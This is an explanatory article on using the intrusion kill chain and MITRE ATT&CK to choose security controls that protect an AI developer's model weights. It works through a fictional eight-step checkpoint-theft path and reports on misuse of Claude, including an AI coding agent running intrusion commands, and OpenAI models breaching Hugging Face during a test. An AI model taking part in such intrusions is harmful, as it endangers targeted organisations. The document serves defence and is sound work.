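# Using the Intrusion Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK to Derive Security Controls at AI Developers

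## The kill chain, the technique catalog and the systems of an AI developer

The intrusion kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK both describe how attackers break into computer networks. The kill chain, which analysts at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin published in 2011, divides an intrusion into seven ordered phases. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of what intruders have done, from dumping passwords to copying files out of cloud storage. Security teams use both to decide where to focus their effort. They find the places in their own systems where an attacker could do what known attackers have done, then look for a safeguard (a control) that would stop or reveal it. This practice is usually called threat-informed defense.

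Companies that train large AI models have their own reason to work this way. Their most valuable asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which they save at intervals in files called checkpoints. Anyone who copies a finished checkpoint can run the model without paying to train it. A thief would mostly go through laptops, cloud accounts, containers and storage services, which intruders have attacked for years at banks, ministries and software firms. Records of those intrusions are therefore relevant to AI developers too. It is less clear how far they apply, since a catalog of past intrusions includes only what somebody noticed and published.

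### The seven phases

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, wrote about well-resourced groups that pursue economic or military secrets over several years. Their complaint was that defenders concentrated on vulnerabilities and began to respond only after a break-in had succeeded. Against a group that returns with fresh exploits, such a defender is always late. They took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, in which a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process, and applied it to the intruder:

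1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote access trojan (a program that gives control of a machine from afar) with an exploit, often inside a PDF or Office file.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the file. Lockheed Martin's response team saw email attachments, websites and USB media most often between 2004 and 2010.
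4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw, a deceived user or a feature that starts programs automatically.
5. Installation: the trojan or a backdoor settles in, so that the attacker can stay.
6. Command and control: the infected machine connects out to a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker now operates it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, which is typically collecting, encrypting and extracting data.

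The kill chain was intended as a tool for planning and measurement. A defender makes a grid with the seven phases down the side and six kinds of response across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In the exploitation row, host intrusion detection can detect an exploit, patching denies it, and data execution prevention can disrupt it once it has started. Empty cells show where the defender might spend money.

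The grid also lets a team judge a defense that has not yet failed. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three failed attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders detected the weaponized file, blocked its delivery, and discovered an exploit they had no mitigation for. In March the attackers reused that exploit but changed the file and the delivery infrastructure, which evaded the earlier detections. By June the defenders had layered detections and mitigations from weaponization to command and control. A team that counted only successful intrusions would have scored all three months the same and missed the layers that failed in March.

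The kill chain approach rests on two premises. The first is that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to make intrusions economical, so what defenders learn from one attempt helps them against the next. All threat-informed defense depends on some version of this claim. The second is that a single mitigation breaks the chain, because the attacker has to complete every phase. This holds only if intrusions follow the pattern in the original model, where a payload crosses a trusted boundary. An attacker who signs in to a cloud service with a stolen password has no payload to build, deliver or install.

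The kill chain is also coarse at the end, where its seventh phase, "actions on objectives", covers moving between machines, searching for data and extracting it. Hutchins and colleagues had reason to accept this because they wanted to push detection toward the earlier phases. But most of the work of stealing a checkpoint would happen inside the network, and a defender there needs to divide the phase into smaller units.

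### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK supplies those smaller units. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the "why" of an action, and a technique is the "how". For example, dumping credentials from an operating system is a technique that serves the tactic of credential access. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique, such as dumping credentials from one particular store of secrets in Windows. A procedure is the specific way one attacker applied a technique, including the tools used, and a single procedure may involve several techniques.

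*MITRE ATT&CK®*, a design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised 2020), traces the catalog to exercises in a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 inside a working part of its own network. One team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect it, on the premise that the attacker was already inside (known as "assume breach"). Both teams needed a common list of attacker behaviors, so MITRE built the first one in September 2013, mainly for Windows. MITRE released it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, then added macOS and Linux in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and sub-techniques in 2020.

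Version 20 of ATT&CK appeared on October 13, 2026. Its Enterprise part, which covers office networks, cloud services and containers, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also lists 178 groups (named attackers), 57 campaigns, 842 pieces of software, 44 mitigations, 703 detection strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components (kinds of logged data that a defender can search). Version 19, released six months earlier, had 222 techniques and the same 44 mitigations. The number of techniques grows faster than the number of mitigations, partly because each mitigation is a broad category that applies to many techniques.

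The entry for Cloud Accounts, a sub-technique of MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020), shows how the parts connect. In its identifier, T1078.004, the digits before the point identify the parent technique and those after it the sub-technique. The entry has 21 procedure examples, of which twelve concern groups, six software and three campaigns. A campaign is a bounded set of intrusions, such as the SolarWinds compromise, in which the attackers used a stolen Office 365 administrator account. The design paper by Strom and colleagues still counted campaigns as groups. The entry also lists seven mitigations, including multi-factor authentication and regular review of privileged accounts, with a note on how each applies to cloud accounts.

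The entry ends with a detection strategy. MITRE introduced detection strategies and analytics in October 2025 with version 18, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported. The strategy is the general approach, and the analytics are the platform-specific rules that implement it. MITRE's *Detection of Abused or Compromised Cloud Accounts for Access and Persistence* (2025) contains four analytics for T1078.004. One detects sign-ins from places too far apart for a single traveler. MITRE names the sign-in logs that this rule needs but leaves the distance threshold to the defender, who must still set it after copying the analytic into a monitoring system.

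In April 2026, version 19 of Enterprise ATT&CK replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Stealth covers hiding and passing for normal activity. Defense Impairment covers breaking security tools, including disabling cloud logs (T1685.002) and altering a cloud firewall (T1686.001). The distinction is useful for choosing controls, because better detection helps find hidden activity, but stopping an attacker from switching off the logs requires logs that an ordinary administrator cannot switch off.

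The split can also make older work misleading. Stealth now has the identifier TA0005, which used to belong to Defense Evasion, so a spreadsheet from 2025 can point to a narrower tactic than its author meant. Parts of MITRE's own text are also out of date. The description of T1078.004, last modified two weeks after the split, still named Defense Evasion as one of the goals that adversaries can achieve with cloud accounts.

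The main difference between ATT&CK and the kill chain is order. Each kill-chain phase depends on the one before it. MITRE describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered, even though the matrix shows them in a row, and adds that a single intrusion may not include them all. For example, an attacker may steal credentials, explore, steal better credentials and explore again. A defender who wants a sequence has to build one from techniques for a particular set of systems.

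MITRE draws the catalog mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, with some published research on techniques that attackers seem likely to adopt. The catalog is not a list of things to fix. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic, and point out that many entries describe actions administrators perform every day, such as looking up a machine's network settings. They recommend a cycle, the simplest form of threat-informed defense, in which defenders gather intelligence, build defenses on it, check whether the defenses work, and improve them.

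### ATLAS, and two uses of ATT&CK

MITRE keeps a companion catalog, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting training data or feeding a model hostile input. MITRE (2026) describes a related first set of test scenarios for AI-enabled systems that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a chatbot reads. A thief who copies a checkpoint out of storage targets accounts, permissions and machines and never has to send the model a prompt, so his methods belong to ATT&CK. The boundary between the catalogs is shifting, however, as MITRE added both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK's Enterprise catalog in version 20.

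AI developers use ATT&CK in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to study how outsiders misuse a model to attack someone else. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted real attacks of this kind by ATT&CK technique in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using a year of investigations at the AI developer Anthropic. Their findings cast doubt on judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or by the number of techniques used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also took up modeling of this kind of misuse in 2026.

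The other use is defending the developer's own laptops, clusters and weights against intruders, which includes choosing security controls. Evidence about misuse of models is a poor guide to this work. A count of the techniques criminals ask a model to help with reflects what they hope to do to their victims, most of whom are not AI developers, and it omits everything intruders do without a model's help. Developers respond to misuse by banning accounts and training the model to refuse, but these measures don't keep an intruder out of a storage bucket.

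### The systems to defend

A technique is of little use until someone links it to a system. For the data center, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a convenient map. It divides the computing environment into four zones, adapting an earlier NIST architecture for supercomputers. The document, SP 800-239, is an initial public draft from July 2026, and NIST took comments on it until September 25, so details may change.

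The computing zone prepares training data, trains models and runs them for users on machines with accelerators such as GPUs. The data storage zone supplies its data, usually from several tiers, with cheap object storage as the base layer for very large volumes. Training also writes frequent checkpoints to storage. The access zone connects these systems to the outside. It authenticates users and administrators, gives them shells and web portals, moves data in and out, and hosts the gateway through which customers' requests reach a model. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, storage, networks and identities. This zone also runs job schedulers and, usually, the monitoring that the security team depends on. When a developer rents its cluster from a cloud provider, the separation between these zones depends mainly on accounts, permissions and network rules.

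Guo and Tomlinson leave out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, which they assign to a related effort. Their map also begins at the data center's edge, while researchers spend their day on the other side of it. Four more systems belong on a developer's map:

- staff laptops, where people write code and keep working credentials;
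- the identity provider, which checks who someone is and lets them into other services;
- the code host, which stores the source code and often some secrets that should not be there;
- the build system, which turns code into the programs and container images that the cluster runs.

An intruder who controls the build system can choose what runs in the computing zone, and one who controls the identity provider can grant administrator rights. A defense limited to the four zones would therefore start too late.

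### Classes of attacker

How much defense a developer needs depends on the attacker. In 2024, RAND, a US research institute, published a scale for judging this, along with a list of attack vectors against model weights. The scale sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), each with a matching security level (SL). A developer reaches SL3, for example, when its protection would probably defeat most attacks of class OC3.

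| Class | Attacker | Approximate scale of one operation | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals in search of easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-level institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
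| OC5 | The most capable institutions, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The steps between OC levels are uneven. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, and an OC5 attacker's methods may be years ahead of anything public. A catalog of published intrusions will therefore help least against OC5 attackers.

### An example developer and an attack on it

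The following example applies the method to a fictional developer with 600 staff, a GPU cluster in a public cloud, and a 2 TB checkpoint in object storage. The cluster runs on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts and supervises containers (packaged programs that share a machine). An attacker who wants the checkpoint takes eight steps.

| Step | Technique | Tactic at this step | What happens | System |
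|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1195.001 Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | Initial access | A researcher installs a software package that the attacker has tampered with | Laptop |
| 2 | T1552.001 Credentials in Files | Credential access | The attacker finds cloud credentials in a file on the laptop | Laptop |
| 3 | T1078.004 Cloud Accounts | Initial access, now to the cloud | The attacker signs in as the researcher | Identity provider, access zone |
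| 4 | T1613 Container and Resource Discovery | Discovery | The attacker lists what runs in the cluster | Management zone |
| 5 | T1611 Escape to Host | Privilege escalation | The attacker breaks out of a container onto the machine beneath it | Computing zone |
| 6 | T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API | Credential access | The attacker obtains the machine's own cloud credentials | Computing zone |
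| 7 | T1530 Data from Cloud Storage | Collection | The attacker reads the checkpoint with those credentials | Data storage zone |
| 8 | T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account | Exfiltration | The attacker copies the checkpoint to an account outside the developer's control | Data storage zone |

Credential access occurs twice in this path, with discovery and privilege escalation in between, and several ATT&CK tactics never occur. In the kill chain, the tampered package covers delivery and exploitation, and the seven remaining steps all fall under "actions on objectives". A grid with one row for that phase would put a container escape and a bulk copy of the weights in the same cell, though they require different controls.

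The path probably requires no more than OC3. MITRE records in its entry for cloud accounts that criminal groups such as Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters used stolen cloud credentials, and that TeamPCP used stolen accounts to insert malicious code into other organizations' build pipelines. These cases show that attackers of this class perform some of the steps, but not that anyone has carried out all eight in sequence against an AI developer.

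Blocking one step in the table does not necessarily stop the attack. Even if the developer makes container escape impossible, the attacker can go straight from step 3 to step 7 if the researcher's account already has permission to read the checkpoint. MITRE warns in the same entry that attackers can use accounts with excessive privileges to harvest data from online storage. A control on step 5 may therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on a permission set elsewhere, so the developer has to consider alternative paths before it can say what any one control achieves.

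### The steps of the method

Deriving working controls from a public catalog takes eight operations. The earliest require the most judgment, because in them the developer decides which attackers to plan for and how much to trust the public record of them. Errors in these decisions affect every later output.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the techniques | Attacker classes of concern; public intrusion reports, with a correction for what they miss | An ordered list of techniques |
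| Map them | The ordered list; an inventory of the developer's systems | The systems in which an attacker could use each technique |
| Turn them into controls | The mapped techniques; a general catalog of controls | Candidate controls for each technique |
| Place the controls | Candidate controls; likely attack paths | A plan of which controls to install, where and in what order |
| Measure coverage | The plan; the controls in operation; a stated test of what counts as a defense | A coverage figure and a list of gaps |
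| Test | The chosen techniques; the live systems | A record of what the controls stopped, revealed or missed |
| Share findings | Test results, incidents and sightings | Reports that other developers can use, and theirs in return |
| Keep the mapping current | New ATT&CK versions, new incidents, changes to the systems | A revised list of techniques, which goes back to the ranking |

MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, which sets a minimum pace for the last row. A developer's own systems may well change faster.

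## Ranking techniques by the attackers an AI developer faces

Version 20 of Enterprise ATT&CK lists 706 techniques and sub-techniques. *Top ATT&CK Techniques*, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, starts from the premise that defending against all of them is impractical. Treating them equally would also waste effort, because the example developer would put as much effort into stopping a technique that works only against Windows servers as into stopping T1530, which the attacker in the eight-step path uses to read the checkpoint.

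A developer can cut the list in five steps:

1. Choose the classes of attacker to plan for.
2. Find the ATT&CK groups whose motives and past targets fit those classes.
3. Collect the techniques that MITRE records for those groups.
4. Remove techniques for platforms that the developer does not run.
5. Score the techniques that remain.

Choosing classes and groups requires evidence about who attacks AI companies. The public evidence is thin, and some of it is secondhand.

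### Operations against AI companies and their staff

Early in 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, relies on two unnamed people for this account. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, so the attribution rests only on the company's own belief. The article identifies internal discussions as a target for other developers to protect, but it does not explain how the intruder got in, so they have no entry technique to add to their lists.

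The phishing of May 2024 is much better documented. *Security Brief*, from the email security company Proofpoint, describes messages to fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organization. The attached archive led to SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan. OpenAI later confirmed that its employees were among the targets. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) explains that the senders posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem, and that the company's filters stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. The attackers also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which a corporate mail filter does not protect.

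Attribution of this campaign is weak. Cisco Talos had earlier suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, and Proofpoint confirmed the language traces but found no further evidence. Proofpoint also kept the sender under a provisional label, which it uses for activity it has not observed often enough to give a permanent one. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but could not tie them to a state objective with high confidence. OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", relying on the assessment of a source it did not name.

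In 2026, a group that Proofpoint tracks as TA419 targeted AI policy experts but, in the reported cases, not AI developers' staff. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February to approach an analyst at a US think tank, and as a former White House science official in July. Victims who followed the group's link reached a fake sign-in window that passed their password and one-time code on to Microsoft. The login succeeded, and the attackers' software was built to capture the resulting session cookie. The same method could work against a researcher's cloud account, which is step 3 of the example path. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reported that Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which are bound to the genuine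 site.

Proofpoint describes TA419 as aligned with China. This is one company's assessment, but it is firmer than the attribution for SweetSpecter because TA419 has a full designation and a record going back to at least April 2025, with targets in think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms.

Rival companies may also want what a developer has. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, relays Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba held more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to train Alibaba's own models on the answers. The operators allegedly used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak. This is evidence of motive, though Anthropic is the only source for the attribution. It provides little evidence about intrusion techniques,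 because the operators had access as customers and did not need to break in.

Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that the intruders in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a host of AI models, were OpenAI's own models taking a cybersecurity test. The breach therefore does not help in choosing attacker groups.

### From attacker classes to a list of techniques

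A developer should plan for at least two of RAND's classes. Criminal syndicates (OC3) already attack cloud accounts elsewhere. OC3 also includes insiders, who need a separate mapping. The suspected Chinese campaigns are a strong reason to include state institutions (OC4). Developers seem to agree; *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their recruitment for this purpose. This hiring reflects their concern but is not evidence of an intrusion.

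The choice also depends on current protection. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that leading AI labs stood at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, these companies can expect to defeat most OC3 attacks at best, and additional controls would matter most against OC4. The example developer therefore plans for both OC3 and OC4. It sets aside OC5, where the catalog helps least, for now.

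The developer next chooses among ATT&CK's 178 Enterprise groups, first by motive. A group that steals technical secrets or extorts companies with stolen data is relevant, while one that defrauds bank customers probably isn't. The developer then narrows the list to groups that have attacked technology companies, cloud accounts or software suppliers. Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters are reasonable candidates for OC3. The attackers behind the SolarWinds compromise, who went through a software supplier, are reasonable candidates for OC4. If a relevant group has no entry in ATT&CK, the developer's analysts can map published reports about it to ATT&CK techniques themselves.

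Weak attribution complicates the ranking. The SugarGh0st emails are well documented, so phishing with a malicious attachment belongs on the list whoever sent them. Adding every technique that Chinese state groups have used elsewhere is a much larger step, because the evidence linking them to the emails is some language traces and an unnamed source. A developer could give full weight to techniques seen in operations against AI companies, and less to those known only from the presumed sponsor's other campaigns.

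The developer then merges the groups' techniques into one list and notes how many groups use each. Long-established groups contribute more entries because analysts have had more years to write about them. The developer can remove techniques for platforms it doesn't use, such as Windows-specific techniques if its servers run Linux and all staff, including finance, use Macs. It can also remove preparations on the attacker's own machines, such as writing malware, from the list of things to block, because it has no control over those machines. For the example developer, 12 groups might yield 310 techniques and sub-techniques, of which 190 remain after these removals (the figures are invented).

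This procedure omits container escape (T1611) if none of the chosen groups has a recorded use of it, even though the developer's cluster consists of containers. A technique's absence from a group's public record is weak evidence that the group never uses it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* starts from the system instead. The analyst draws the system's data flows, marks the components whose failure would be worst, and looks for techniques that could affect them, for instance by filtering the ATT&CK matrix by platform. The example developer should add any technique it finds this way that is missing from the groups' records.

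### Three components of a score

*Top ATT&CK Techniques* scores each technique on prevalence, choke point and actionability. Picus Security, a vendor that built the method into its testing product, published the center's definitions in 2022.

Prevalence is how often attackers use a technique, adjusted for how recently they used it. The data came from a collection of sightings that ran from April 2019 to July 2021. According to Microsoft, which took part in the project, it contained 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques. The sample is large but old, and a technique may be common in it because criminals run it automatically against thousands of companies. A low count is also ambiguous. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of all techniques appeared in none of them.

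A technique's choke point score is higher when many other techniques come directly before and after it. The center took these sequences from public threat reports. Microsoft's example is process injection, running malicious code inside a legitimate program, which attackers can reach in many ways and follow with many different actions. Blocking such a technique should disrupt many attacks at once. But a developer's choke points depend on its own permissions and networks, so a score derived from intrusions at other companies is only a first guess.

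Actionability measures how much a defender can do about a technique. The score rises with the number of published detection rules and standard controls, such as those in NIST's SP 800-53, that apply to it. This favors work that a small team can finish quickly, but it also lowers the rank of any technique that has no published detection rule yet, even one that leads directly to the model weights.

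The project's calculator lets an organization enter its operating systems, the controls and rule collections it uses, and how well it monitors its network, processes, files and cloud services. The center also produced a ready-made list of the top ten techniques from 22 ransomware attacks. That list suits a company mainly worried about criminals encrypting its files. An attacker who quietly copies a model checkpoint has a different aim and may use few of the same techniques in the later stages of the attack.

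In February, Sundar (2026) set out a plan for a replacement method, TAT2, in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*. TAT2 would take prevalence from published vendor reports, and actionability from ATT&CK's detection strategies and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mappings of techniques to controls. It would have a fully documented scoring model and no fixed list, so that each organization works out its own order. Sundar does not mention choke points. The plan refers to version 18 of ATT&CK, which is now two versions old. In late October 2026 the center's project page still described the original method, and the posts listed on its blog on November 20 included no release of the new one.

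### The example path under two weightings

A simple way to combine the components is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × prevalence) + (w₂ × choke point) + (w₃ × actionability)

The three weights add up to 1. The table applies them to the eight-step path, using invented component scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Weighting A gives 0.6 to prevalence, Weighting B gives 0.6 to choke point, and both give 0.2 to each of the other two components.

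| Technique | Prevalence | Choke point | Actionability | Score A (rank) | Score B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1195.001 Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.4 (5) | 3.6 (7) |
| T1552.001 Credentials in Files | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7.0 (2) | 5.4 (5) |
| T1078.004 Cloud Accounts | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.6 (1) | 8.2 (1) |
| T1613 Container and Resource Discovery | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 (8) | 2.6 (8) |
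| T1611 Escape to Host | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.2 (7) | 4.0 (6) |
| T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5.0 (4) | 5.8 (3) |
| T1530 Data from Cloud Storage | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5.6 (3) | 8.0 (2) |
| T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3.6 (6) | 5.6 (4) |

Credentials in Files scores 1.4 points higher than Data from Cloud Storage under weighting A and 2.6 points lower under weighting B. If the weight on actionability stays at 0.2, their order reverses when the weight on prevalence falls below 0.46. The choice of weights could therefore determine whether the developer's next project is clearing passwords off laptops or restricting who can read checkpoints.

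Cloud Accounts ranks first and Container and Resource Discovery ranks last under both weightings. For techniques whose rank changes, the attacker class gives a reason to prefer one weighting. Past frequency is informative about criminals who reuse the same methods against many victims, which favors A for OC3. An OC4 attacker can more easily replace a common method with a rare one but, in this path, still has to read the checkpoint from storage, which favors B. A developer should choose the weights before seeing the ranking, or it will be tempted to pick weights that favor projects it already wanted.

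### Why the number of techniques is a poor measure of an attacker

The scores rank techniques, but a developer with limited time may also want to rank the groups it has chosen. The easy way is to count each group's techniques, which assumes that a group with more techniques is more capable. Guru and colleagues' study of Claude misuse is useful here because it compares many attackers on a common scale.

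Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected these from all the accounts banned for such activity because investigators had enough detail to map what the users did. For each account, Anthropic's staff summarized the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 distinct techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics in that version. A few came from ATT&CK's catalog for mobile devices.

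Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. When the parts are multiplied, a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. A novice who stumbles into making a self-spreading exploit has no malicious intent, and someone who builds working malware may have no known victim, so multiplying would rate both as harmless. Adding gives both a score above zero, but the resulting score measures how concerning the misuse is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

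Most users wanted help with preparation. Develop Capabilities appeared in 574 accounts (69%), and malware development, which is part of that technique, appeared in 560. Hiding or scrambling files followed at 64.7%, collecting data from a local system at 55.9%, and impairing defenses at 54.9%. Cloud manipulation and container escape, which matter most in the example path, were comparatively rare. The figures count requests to Claude rather than intrusions, so they don't justify lowering the scores of T1078.004 or T1611.

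Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Some of the gap may come from how they built the score, since they list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight.

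The number of techniques was a much weaker predictor of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. Technical skill was about as weak, at 0.28, after the researchers removed the skill component from the score so that skill would not be correlated with itself. The median account used 16 techniques, which might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk users had a comparable profile, and several low-risk users had more than 30 techniques, so a ranking by number of techniques would have placed GTG-1002 below some of the least dangerous users. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to how the group connected its techniques. It linked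 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary penetration-testing tools, and the agent ran the commands, read the results and chose what to do next.

Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology firms, and entered only a few. Its attribution is open to question. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", but independent agencies had not confirmed this at the time, and the Chinese embassy called it unfounded speculation. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute noted in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) that Anthropic had not revealed how it reached its conclusion. The argument about counting techniques does not depend on who the attackers were, but it does depend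 on Anthropic's own risk score, which includes the impact of a campaign the company already knew to be serious.

The study also found that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Requests shifted toward work inside a victim's network, with more account discovery and less malware development. Guru and colleagues infer that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things without greater skill, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A change in which cases investigators documented well could also have changed the share. The data come from one company and omit attackers who used other models, used none, or escaped notice. The rise is a reason to watch for such a trend, but it does not show how quickly attackers in general are becoming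 more dangerous.

The example developer should therefore rank groups by motive, past targets and evidence that they can complete an intrusion. RAND describes its attacker classes partly by how many people an operation employs, but automation makes headcount a weaker guide to what an attacker can do. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign. If that estimate is roughly right, a team the size of an OC3 group might sustain an operation that once needed many more people, and the developer should not remove a technique from its OC3 list just because it takes a lot of labor.

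## Correcting the ranking for what public reports miss

A technique's prevalence score depends on how often analysts have recorded it. Before a behavior reaches ATT&CK, an attacker has to use it in an intrusion, someone has to detect the intrusion, investigators have to work out what the attacker did, someone has to publish the account, and an analyst has to match that account to a technique. Some behaviors are more likely than others to be lost at each stage, so a developer that ranks techniques by their public record should know which ones the record probably undercounts.

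### What drops out between an intrusion and the catalog

Pennington (2024), in *Introducing MITRE ATT&CK for Cyber Threat Intelligence Training*, uses the term visibility bias for data that cover activity where there are sensors and miss activity elsewhere. Of the reports behind the technique examples for ATT&CK's groups, 92% came from security vendors, 5% from the press and 3% from governments. That part of the course dates from November 2020, so the shares may have changed. A vendor mostly sees what its products record on its customers' machines. Strom and colleagues acknowledge in their design paper that far less threat data exists for Linux and macOS than for Windows, which matters to a developer that trains models on Linux servers and gives its researchers Macs.

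Investigators favor behavior they already know, which Pennington calls availability bias. They also depend on logs. If nobody logged who read which file in a storage bucket, investigators can establish that data left the company but not how the attacker reached it.

The largest loss of data probably occurs at publication. Strom and colleagues write that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly". Which incidents are reported depends partly on how interesting the victim is and how willing it is to talk (victim bias), and partly on marketing, which favors new groups and striking methods over familiar ones (novelty bias). Novelty bias can inflate a technique's count as well as shrink it, but undercounting is more common. For example, nobody published the entry technique used in the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, so the counts omit it.

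In the last stage, MITRE's rules bar its analysts from using leaked or classified material as a basis for threat intelligence. Analysts should also not assume a technique unless the source states it or the event could not have happened any other way. For example, if a report describes command traffic over HTTP, they should not infer that it used the usual port. This rule prevents guesswork, but it also leaves out steps that the attacker must have taken in some form and that the report's author did not describe.

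The rules on evidence have changed, at least on paper. In 2020, Strom and colleagues distinguished four grades:

- reported: public sources describe real attackers using the behavior;
- reported, non-public: the evidence of use is private, but public sources show that the technique exists;
- underreported: attackers probably use it, but sensitivities about sources keep the evidence from circulating;
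- unreported: no source describes real use, as with some newly published offensive research.

MITRE could previously admit a technique on any of the four, with discretion for the weaker ones. Its *Contribute* page now rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and behavior seen only in red-team exercises (authorized mock attacks). But MITRE still says in its FAQ that it uses public research on new techniques that resemble what attackers commonly do. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a developer should not count on finding a technique in ATT&CK before someone has caught an attacker using it. MITRE also gives priority to commonly used behaviors and to groups of broad relevance, so a method that works only against the few companies with frontier model weights could wait a long time for an entry.

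A developer who reads only the group pages can miss more evidence. Under the 2020 rules, a group's page focuses on what its members did directly, and actions that malware performs by itself belong on the malware's page. The list of techniques for a chosen group should therefore include those of its software. Reports about unnamed attackers may appear only as references in a technique's text.

### Why a count measures reporting as well as use

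Suppose attackers use two techniques equally often. The first is a malicious email attachment, which mail filters and antivirus software look for. The second is reading cloud storage with valid credentials (T1530), which resembles ordinary work. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Malicious attachment | Reading cloud storage |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that use the technique | 1,000 | 1,000 |
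| Share in which someone detects it | 40% | 5% |
| Share of those in which investigators identify it | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those that somebody publishes | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that analysts add to the catalog | 80% | 80% |
| Expected examples in the catalog | 16 | 2 |

The attachment appears eight times as common, although only the detection rate differs. The expected number of catalog examples is

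use × detection × identification × publication × coding

so a developer that knew the four rates could divide by them and recover the true frequency. Nobody knows them. Division also can't help with a technique that has no examples at all. With an expected count of two, the chance that the catalog contains none is about 14% if the intrusions are independent, even though attackers used the technique a thousand times.

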